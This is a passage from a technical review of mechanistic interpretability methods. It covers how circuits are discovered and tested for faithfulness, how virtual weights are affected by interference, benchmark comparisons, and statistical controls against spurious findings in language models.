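*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a test, in a study that kept the task the same and varied only the frequency of the words. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words. It began with five words and a target word, continued with ten other words, and then repeated the first five, after which the model had to predict the target. Four sets of lists each used words from a single frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the model's training data, and a fifth set mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each set on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

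The circuits looked specialised because their edges differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But when the researchers tested every circuit on every band, edges that ACDC had found for only one band improved accuracy on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between prompts from different bands also left the copying intact. The researchers conclude that the models use the same computation for rare and common words, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

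The repeated runs suggest an explanation, because ACDC returned different circuits from different samples of words even within one band. The model seems to have several interchangeable routes for the same information, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

A negative result like this could also come from a test that can't detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue indicating which one to apply. They selected six models in which ablation had shown that the rules depend on different components. In those models, the same procedure found differences in both the circuits and what they computed. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, as in the copying task, the circuits differed by frequency band but worked on the other bands.

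When running a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every selected component, including those the algorithm removed. Doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, and it hid the fact that different circuits were interchangeable.

The families in GPT-2 may still be real despite these results. Changing the order of the names changes how a model can find the recipient, whereas changing word frequency leaves the copying rule the same. Franco and colleagues also found different signals entering the same head, while the frequency study did not test for differences inside a component or between token positions. One could settle the question by replacing the signals that a head receives on one kind of prompt with those from the other and checking whether it still finds the right name. Until then, different circuits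 are weak evidence of different mechanisms, and distinguishing them is a problem for circuit discovery in general.

### Virtual weights

The other approach avoids comparing prompts. A feature always writes the same vectors to the residual stream, and another feature always reads the stream in the same direction, so the strength of the direct connection between them is fixed. This strength is their virtual weight. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a cross-layer transcoder,

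V(s→t) = eₜ · Σ dₛ(ℓ)

where eₜ is the target's encoder vector, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector that the source writes in layer ℓ, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last one before the target's.

The "Texas" feature in the earlier invented example writes (1, 0) in layer 3 and (0, 1) in layer 4. If a feature in layer 5 has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.3), the virtual weight between them is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. On a prompt where the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, it adds 1.6 to the layer 5 feature's input at the same token. The virtual weight is 0.8 on every prompt, though the activation may differ.

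An edge in an attribution graph is this product plus whatever attention heads carry from the source to the target. Virtual weights leave out this second part because it changes with the attention weights. They describe the computation at a single token and don't show how information gets there from other tokens.

The main difficulty with virtual weights is interference. A residual stream with a few thousand entries has room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions, so a dictionary with millions of features must use directions that overlap. In a plane, for instance, three features can at best point 120 degrees apart, and then any two have a dot product of −0.5. If each feature is meant to pass on only its own signal, with a weight of 1, it also has an unwanted connection of −0.5 to each of the other two.

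Such connections, called interference weights, are useless or even harmful, and exist only because features share limited space. Some are large. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

Interference affects an attribution graph for one prompt much less, because an inactive feature contributes nothing however large its weights are. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team began studying attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. They consider interference a central obstacle to moving from single examples to an account of the whole model.

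### Filtering by joint activity

A natural remedy is to check which features are active together on real text, since a connection between features that never are can hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues combine this information with the virtual weight in a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over many tokens of text. The result is the source's average contribution to the target, giving more weight to tokens where the target is more active. The researchers chose this weighting because weak activations often mix unrelated concepts.

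Suppose two features have a virtual weight of 5 between them but are never active together. The product of their activations, aₛaₜ, is then always 0, so their TWERA is also 0. Another pair has a virtual weight of 0.2, but the average product of their activations is 6 and the target's average activation is 2, so their TWERA is 0.2 × 6 / 2 = 0.6. The first pair ranks far above the second by raw weight but below it by TWERA.

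For the feature that promotes names of games, ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections. It kept the sensible ones that had already ranked high, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

But TWERA misses inhibition. If the virtual weight is −5 and the source always switches the target off when active, the two features are never active together, and their TWERA is 0, just as if the connection were interference. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the closer their TWERA is to 0. Inhibition helps determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines, because features for familiar people and topics suppress features for being unable to answer.

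TWERA can also overstate the importance of features that are often active together for some other reason. For example, a virtual weight of 0.01, an average product of 400 and an average target activation of 2 give a TWERA of 2, more than three times that of the useful-looking connection above. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the measure raises the ranking of some very weak connections as well as removing interference.

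They also looked for unused weights more broadly, checking the connections of 1,000 features in their 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this text. Some of these connections may matter on rarer text, so the researchers treat the result only as suggestive of interference.

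### All the two-digit sums

Another remedy is to study only the features involved in one narrow task, which leaves out most sources of interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model.

Because the prompts covered every case, the researchers could completely describe a feature's behaviour on the task. They drew a grid with a on one axis and b on the other, and marked where the feature was active at the "=" sign. A feature for "the first number is about 30" makes a band across the grid, a feature for a given sum makes a diagonal line, and a feature for a pair of last digits makes a regular pattern of dots.

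The virtual weights between these features were mostly easy to interpret. Features for a single number feed into lookup features, which feed into features for properties of the sum. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Rough estimates of the sum follow parallel paths and combine with the last digit near the end. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

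The study recovered much of the algorithm behind the trace of 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics" because it shows connections between rules of thumb like those Nikankin and colleagues had found. This may not be the simplest description of the computation, since transcoders may lose the circular structure in how models represent numbers. The virtual weights also cover only the steps after attention has brought both numbers to the "=" sign.

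Few tasks allow this approach, because it requires a complete list of inputs and correct answers. Addition has such a list, but nobody can list every request that a model ought to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues still had some success with refusals, finding that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. They found most other connections across the model hard to understand.

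### Measuring interference in a small model

These studies inferred interference from unrelated labels or a lack of joint activity. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured it by its effect on a model's predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, adding the transcoder's error back in. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output words, including those that pass through attention heads.

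They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that connects a source with activation s to the logit of a word with probability p, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

Suppose a source has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and is otherwise inactive. It has a weight of 2 to a word whose probability at those tokens is 0.0001, and a weight of 1 to a word whose probability is 0.5. The first weight has an effectiveness of about 0.000002, and the second about 0.00125. The smaller weight is more than 600 times as effective because changing the logit of a very unlikely word hardly affects the prediction.

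Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction loss when a weight is removed. If removing the weight lowers the loss, the weight is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but for many weights it takes far more computation. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a reliable average requires a lot of text.

In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the model's training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness, "E" came second, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. The "utions" weight is strong evidence for interference because it connects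 two tokens, so it can't result from a badly learned feature.

Large weights can be helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text connected most strongly to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters. Across the model, however, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

The measure of effectiveness also handles inhibition better than TWERA. For each weight leading to a feature, Turner and colleagues calculate what the feature's activation would be without that weight. If a feature receives +2 from one source and −3 from another, it is inactive, so TWERA gives the second connection no importance. The new measure counts the change from removing the −3, which would leave an input of +2 and could activate the feature.

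This helped to explain a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but almost equal and opposite contributions through attention cancelled them. The weights with the most effect were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention excites the feature throughout certain passages of code, and the negative weights keep it off at spaces and tabs, so it is active mainly at line breaks.

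Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The model's original loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Most of the weights therefore matter very little, but 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, which is 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches that count, made the predictions much worse.

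A better measure might not reduce the number much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. More encouragingly, the most helpful 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total benefit. Extrapolated to all the weights, 2.4% would be about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model, and this estimate assumes that the effects of removing many weights at once add up.

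Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's weights. They suspect that so many weights remain because tokens and features are the wrong units. For example, if the model treats words of the same language or part of speech alike, a few connections between those categories could replace thousands between individual tokens.

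## Testing whether a circuit is faithful to the model

A circuit is a proposal about how a model works, whether researchers derive it from one prompt, many prompts or the weights. They test it by removing parts of the model and checking what still works. These tests measure several properties, and a circuit can have some without the others.

### The properties and their formulas

Choose a metric m for the model's output on a set of prompts, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Let m(M) be its average for the intact model, m(C) after ablating everything outside the circuit C, m(M∖C) after ablating the circuit itself, and m(∅) after ablating everything. Arora and colleagues then define

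faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and −1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3, its faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0, the circuit completeness is (0 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.2.

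A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task alone. Sufficiency differs slightly from faithfulness, which requires the circuit to do the task as well as the model does and no better. If the model answers 70% of questions correctly and the circuit answers 90%, the circuit is sufficient but not very faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures sufficiency by accuracy and faithfulness by the KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the model's.

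A circuit is necessary if the model can't do the task without it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure necessity with a score called kill, which is 1 minus the circuit completeness when both use the same ablation. A high kill score can be misleading, because removing parts that every task needs will disable this task too. They therefore also subtract the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient method matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but in three tasks, removing its circuits damaged other tasks more than the task itself.

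Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Without this condition, the whole model would pass the other tests, since it is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself. Mechanistic faithfulness means that a replacement model computes its outputs in the same way as the original model. A table of all the original model's answers would be sufficient, because it reproduces the outputs, but it would not respond as the model does to changes in an internal activation.

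In practice these goals conflict. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The ratio above can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. To avoid this problem, some researchers use a distance that increases whether the circuit falls short or overshoots, such as the |m(M) − m(C)| used in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Faithfulness can also be very low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the circuits of sparse features that one team actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

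### When either of two units is enough

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two units, A or B, is active, and both are active on the prompt. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, as in the earlier network that computes min(1, a + b), so both units score zero on a test that removes one unit at a time.

The circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1, because A alone produces the full output. But the model without A also produces the full output, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, which is the worst possible value. Only the circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete.

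*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and distinguishes it from an AND gate, where the output needs every unit, and an ADDER gate, where each unit contributes its own share. With two equal units, the circuits score as follows.

| Gate | Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {A} | 1 | 1 |
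| AND | {A} | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | {A} | ½ | ½ |
| Any of the three | {A, B} | 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, removing A is enough to disable the behaviour, but A can't produce it alone. The smallest fully faithful circuit therefore contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest fully complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. An algorithm that optimises for faithfulness and small size will thus drop half of an OR gate by design, and which half it drops may vary from run to run.

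Testing every combination of units would solve the problem, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations. Chen and colleagues instead run the usual search in both directions. Noising starts from the normal run and replaces one activation at a time with its value from a contrasting prompt. Denoising starts from the contrasting run and restores one normal activation at a time. In the OR gate, restoring A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds A. In the AND gate, restoring A alone leaves the output at 0, but replacing A alone lowers it from 1 to 0, so noising finds A. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

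Chen and colleagues checked these labels on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, and removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. Part of this result follows from how the labels are defined, because an edge gets the OR label only if removing it alone has little effect. The labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges get the AND label, so they keep the two circuits about the same size.

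They found that OR gates typically join several backup paths for one function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions. Backup can be more complicated than an OR gate. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

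When researchers patched each group of heads and let the rest of the model respond, the main heads had an effect of 0.14 on the logit difference and the backups 0.74. This ranking is misleading because patching the main heads activates the backups. They therefore repeated the test with some later components held at their original values, so that those components couldn't compensate. The main heads then had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

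Holding other units fixed doesn't help with a plain OR gate, because B's original value is enough to produce the output, so A and B have to be removed together. A stricter definition of completeness, which Kevin Wang and colleagues used for the original "Mary and John" circuit, covers both cases. It requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same set of units is removed from both. For the circuit {A} in an OR gate, removing A leaves the circuit with an output of 0 and the model with 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. But there are too many sets to try them all, and Chen and colleagues note that results from a small sample can be unreliable, so most recent work uses the simpler formula.

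### What to put in place of the removed parts

All these scores depend on what "removing" a unit means. The three usual choices are setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or swapping in its value from another prompt. Suppose a circuit's main unit adds 3 to the logit difference, but only if a helper unit outside the circuit has a value of at least 1. The helper's value is 2 on questions about capitals and 0 on other text.

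- With zero ablation, the helper is at 0 and the circuit fails.
- With an average over general text, of which a tenth is questions about capitals, the helper is at 0.2 and the circuit fails.
- With an average over questions about capitals, the helper is at 2 and the circuit works.
- With a value from the Oakland prompt, the helper is at 2 and the circuit works.

The same circuit can thus have a faithfulness of 0 or 1, depending on the ablation. With zero ablation, the helper counts as part of the mechanism because the answer depends on it. If the researcher instead swaps in a value from a similar prompt, the helper counts as background, because it doesn't distinguish Dallas from Oakland. Both ablations are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also states which one they used.

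*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often change the scores of published circuits significantly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such changes affect which of two circuits looks better. They took circuits that people had found for four tasks, made many altered versions of the same size, and ranked them by faithfulness under each kind of ablation. They then checked how often each circuit gave a good answer on new prompts, always using swapped-in activations.

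When the task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", measuring faithfulness with swapped-in activations ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs. Zero ablation did so in 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher did worse on new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the known "Mary and John" circuit with altered versions, replacing activations with averages gave the wrong order in 33.9% of pairs, and replacing them with zeros did so in only 3.9%.

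Errors also occurred among circuits that ACDC and three other automatic methods had found for these tasks. Even with swapped-in activations, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In these pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also expected, because the faithfulness score compares all the output probabilities, while the check on new prompts uses only the answer.

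Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong orderings to changes in the signals a circuit receives from outside it. To test this, they selected 100 wrongly ordered pairs and restored some of the original outside signals. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the order and also did so on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the components' outside inputs was enough, typically those of a single component. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often it could also reverse a correct order.

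### How attribution graphs fare

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, which matches the original model exactly as long as no one intervenes. Ablating a feature in the replacement model would mostly confirm the graph's arithmetic. The informative test is to perturb the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this in two ways.

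One experiment ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. It compared each change, as a share of the later feature's original activation, with the influence the graph gives for that pair. The Spearman (rank) correlation between the two averaged 0.72. In scatter plots for three prompts, few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

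This rank correlation is good evidence that the graph puts most effects in roughly the right order, so researchers can use the graph to choose which features to test. It is weaker evidence about effect sizes. If three pairs have influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and measured effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, the rank correlation is 1. Since influence has no sign, the correlation also can't show whether the graph distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

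Interventions also agree with the graph partly because they are almost bound to confirm direct edges, as in the Dallas experiments. If a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, the real test is whether suppressing A reduces C's activation. A correlation that includes direct neighbours probably overstates how well the graph predicts such indirect effects.

In the other experiment, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, and compared the effects on each later layer. Each time, they changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector or added a random vector at a single token position. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

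These figures are consistent. If the predicted change has the same length as the real one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the squared length. So after one layer, the replacement model gets the size of the change about right, but its direction is off by roughly 37 degrees. The direction gets gradually worse over later layers. The size can become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries, perhaps because the local replacement model holds the normalisation scales fixed while the original model adjusts them.

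A graph is therefore more reliable for what happens soon after a feature becomes active than for a long chain of consequences. The results don't justify treating the number on a path through ten layers as the size of a real effect. They also don't cover effects that come from changes in attention, since the researchers froze the attention weights in both models. The case studies did better than the layer-by-layer figures would suggest, but their interventions were often stronger than setting a feature to zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

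*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a related test on an image generator, ablating features in the original model and measuring the effect on other features. It reports that per-layer transcoders predicted these effects about as well as they did in the language model. The tests were not identical and used graphs chosen for case studies, so the result suggests only that the approach isn't limited to text.

### A shared benchmark

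Until 2025, most teams tested their methods on their own tasks with their own metrics. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks: "Mary and John" sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark counts addition and subtraction separately, and likewise easy and hard science questions, but it doesn't test every model on every task, so there are 12 model-task pairs. For example, it leaves out arithmetic for Gemma and Qwen because they split numbers into single digits.

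A method has to rank the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, replaces everything else with activations from a fixed contrasting prompt, and measures faithfulness at each size. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
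- CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model answer correctly, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance. Because the scores cover circuits of many sizes, a method does well only if its small circuits also work, so the scores reward a form of minimality.

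In the original results, the best method overall was the version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) that interpolates the model's input. Patching every edge exactly did not always do better. It had a CMD of 0.02 on "Mary and John" with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to use fewer examples for the exact method, and because it still scores each edge alone, which misses joint effects like those in an OR gate. Later entries combined methods. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) improved on EAP-IG by using its scores as the starting point for a trained selection of edges.

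By September 2026, a trained method was first on the official leaderboard. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method gives every component a score and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a random circuit size k.
2. Keep roughly the k components with the highest scores, and replace the others with activations from the contrasting prompt. Components near the cut-off get a mixture of the two.
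3. Adjust the scores to strengthen the right answer.

Because the size changes at every step, one training run produces a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes.

A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and a second one, which is that the area under the curve depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the part of the curve between half the model and all of it. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts only whether the circuit prefers the right answer.

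Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuits from Matryoshka attribution with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which trains on sets of components whose removal does the most damage. Over the 12 pairs, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. JuntaLearner also did better on necessity and on sparing other tasks, while Matryoshka attribution found faithful circuits at smaller sizes. The difference follows from the training, in which JuntaLearner removes the circuit and Matryoshka attribution removes everything else.

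Which method leads therefore depends on the measure. Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR, but the original EAP-IG results average about 0.06 on CMD, much better than either newer method. The comparison is uneven because EAP-IG selected single connections, while the newer circuits consisted of whole components, each of which brings in many connections. The benchmark also can't evaluate attribution graphs like Anthropic's, because the circuits it tests have to be parts of the model itself.

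A separate track tests claims about what a unit represents. If certain units store the carried 1 in 17 + 25, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best results came from a method that uses the proposed variable to learn directions in the activations. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, which supports doubts about whether features are always worth training.

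### Circuits for a single question

The benchmark averages over many similar prompts, but an attribution graph explains just one. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for circuits that explain one answer, using the model's own heads, MLP layers and connections. They found that the usual faithfulness ratio is unreliable on single questions. Their metric L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. On one marketing question, L was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on a corrupted version of the question, and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. The corruption lowered the model's L by only 0.12, so the ratio is 0.26 / 0.12, or more than 2.

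They replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1)

L(M) and L(C) are the values for the model and the circuit, and L(M′) is the model's value on the corrupted question. If the old ratio is f, NDF is 1 − |1 − f|, or zero if that is negative. Ratios of 0.6 and 1.4 therefore both give an NDF of 0.6, and the circuit above gets zero.

Ordinary edge scores gave poor circuits for single questions, but circuits found on a paraphrase sometimes worked well on the original. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They scored the edges and built a circuit for each of the ten versions, then kept the circuit with the highest NDF on the original. They tested this with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3% of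 the total, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach that level.

The often-quoted summary is that 1.3% of the connections recover about 60% of the model's performance on a question. The 60% measures how close the circuit comes to the model's preference among the options, not the share of questions it answers correctly. It is also the best of ten attempts, chosen by the same score on the same question, so a typical attempt would score lower.

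Some evidence suggests that the selected circuits aren't just the result of chance. For one "Mary and John" prompt, the circuits from the different versions had 66 edges in common out of 500. In another experiment, on 32 sentences where GPT-2 small strongly preferred a stereotypical pronoun, ablating gender-related features found through the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. Measured in probability, however, the bias averaged 0.542, and ablating features found through even the best circuits reduced it by only 0.063.

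NDF tests only whether a circuit can produce the answer on its own. If the model has two routes to the answer, a query circuit containing only one of them can score 1, as {A} does in the OR gate. The edges also connect whole heads and MLP layers, so a list of 5,000 edges narrows down where the computation happens but shows much less about its steps than a graph of features does.

### Explanation or source of hypotheses

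Wu and Barez consider it an advantage that their circuits are part of the original model, since a replacement model may not capture how the original works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection more generally, comparing the replacement model to an animal that biologists study in place of another species. A graph primarily explains the replacement model, and matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs.

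This objection holds for outputs, but researchers also have evidence from perturbation tests, which compare the internal states of the two models, and from swaps such as Texas for California, which change what the original model writes. The essay acknowledges that researchers use the original model to measure the effects of changing a feature. Still, each intervention confirms only the part of the graph it tests.

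Ameisen and colleagues accept this limit and treat attribution graphs as hypotheses that interventions must confirm, so a wrong edge leads only to a failed experiment. They don't measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because they deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts. They also consider necessity too strict a test for mechanisms that work in parallel, since a model can use a mechanism that it could do without.

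The standard works well when a researcher studies one prompt and tests the main steps, but a graph used as a source of hypotheses can also leave out mechanisms. Researchers don't design experiments for a mechanism hidden in an error node or in frozen attention. The correlation of 0.72 doesn't reveal these gaps either, because it covers only pairs of features that the transcoder found.

When software traces thousands of prompts, it is harder to treat the graphs as hypotheses. A researcher who compares edges across a thousand graphs is using the edges as measurements, and has usually tested very few of them. The software should also run interventions on a random sample of the edges, so that the researcher can estimate how many of the untested edges would fail the same test.

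## Telling a real circuit from an artefact

A circuit can pass a test by luck, and this happens more often as software tests more circuits. Suppose a program tests 1,000 candidate circuits that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. It will accept about 50 of them. If instead 20 of the 1,000 are real and the test detects 80% of those, the program will accept about 16 real circuits and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of the circuits it accepts will be false.

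Automatic labels are weak evidence that a circuit is real, because a language model will describe almost any group of units it is given. Even descriptions of random groups scored above chance in Patel and colleagues' feature-detection test.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest way to account for testing many circuits is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 circuits, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005 instead of 0.05, and the chance of accepting any false circuit is then at most 5%.

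In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, which taught neuroscientists the need to correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of Google's BERT language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

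The correction for multiple testing works only if researchers count every test. If they try each circuit with five ablation settings and keep the best result, a useless circuit has up to a 23% chance of passing, assuming the settings give independent results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits.

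### Explanations of untrained networks

Some false findings don't arise by chance, so no statistical correction will remove them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens highlighted in a passage.

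In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding. A random network still passes on information about which word is in the input, and an autoencoder can recover that information. In one network with random layers, for example, a feature was active on the word "small", and its description correctly mentioned size even though the layers had not learned anything. Another feature, active on the fragment "lat", got a description that began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits almost any text.

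In later layers, the features of trained networks were active on a wider range of words than those of random networks, which were mostly active on only one or a few. So learned features may still be meaningful, but a high average description score can't establish that they are. Heap and colleagues studied autoencoders, not the transcoders used for attribution graphs, but researchers score the descriptions of both in much the same way.

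*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. At every layer of the trained BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only at the middle layers.

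The control can also confirm a finding. Probes on Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure.

Circuits are harder to test this way. An untrained network can't answer the Dallas question, so it has no comparable behaviour for a circuit to explain, and researchers may have to randomise only part of the model. The test also requires many networks. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so meeting the corrected threshold for 1,000 circuits would take at least 19,999 of them. The test is more practical for checking a method or a few important findings than for screening every circuit.

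### Circuits that change with the sample

Even a method that finds real structure may return a different circuit for each sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used bootstrap resampling to create 100 new prompt sets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. They then found a circuit for each set and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the circuits overlapped.

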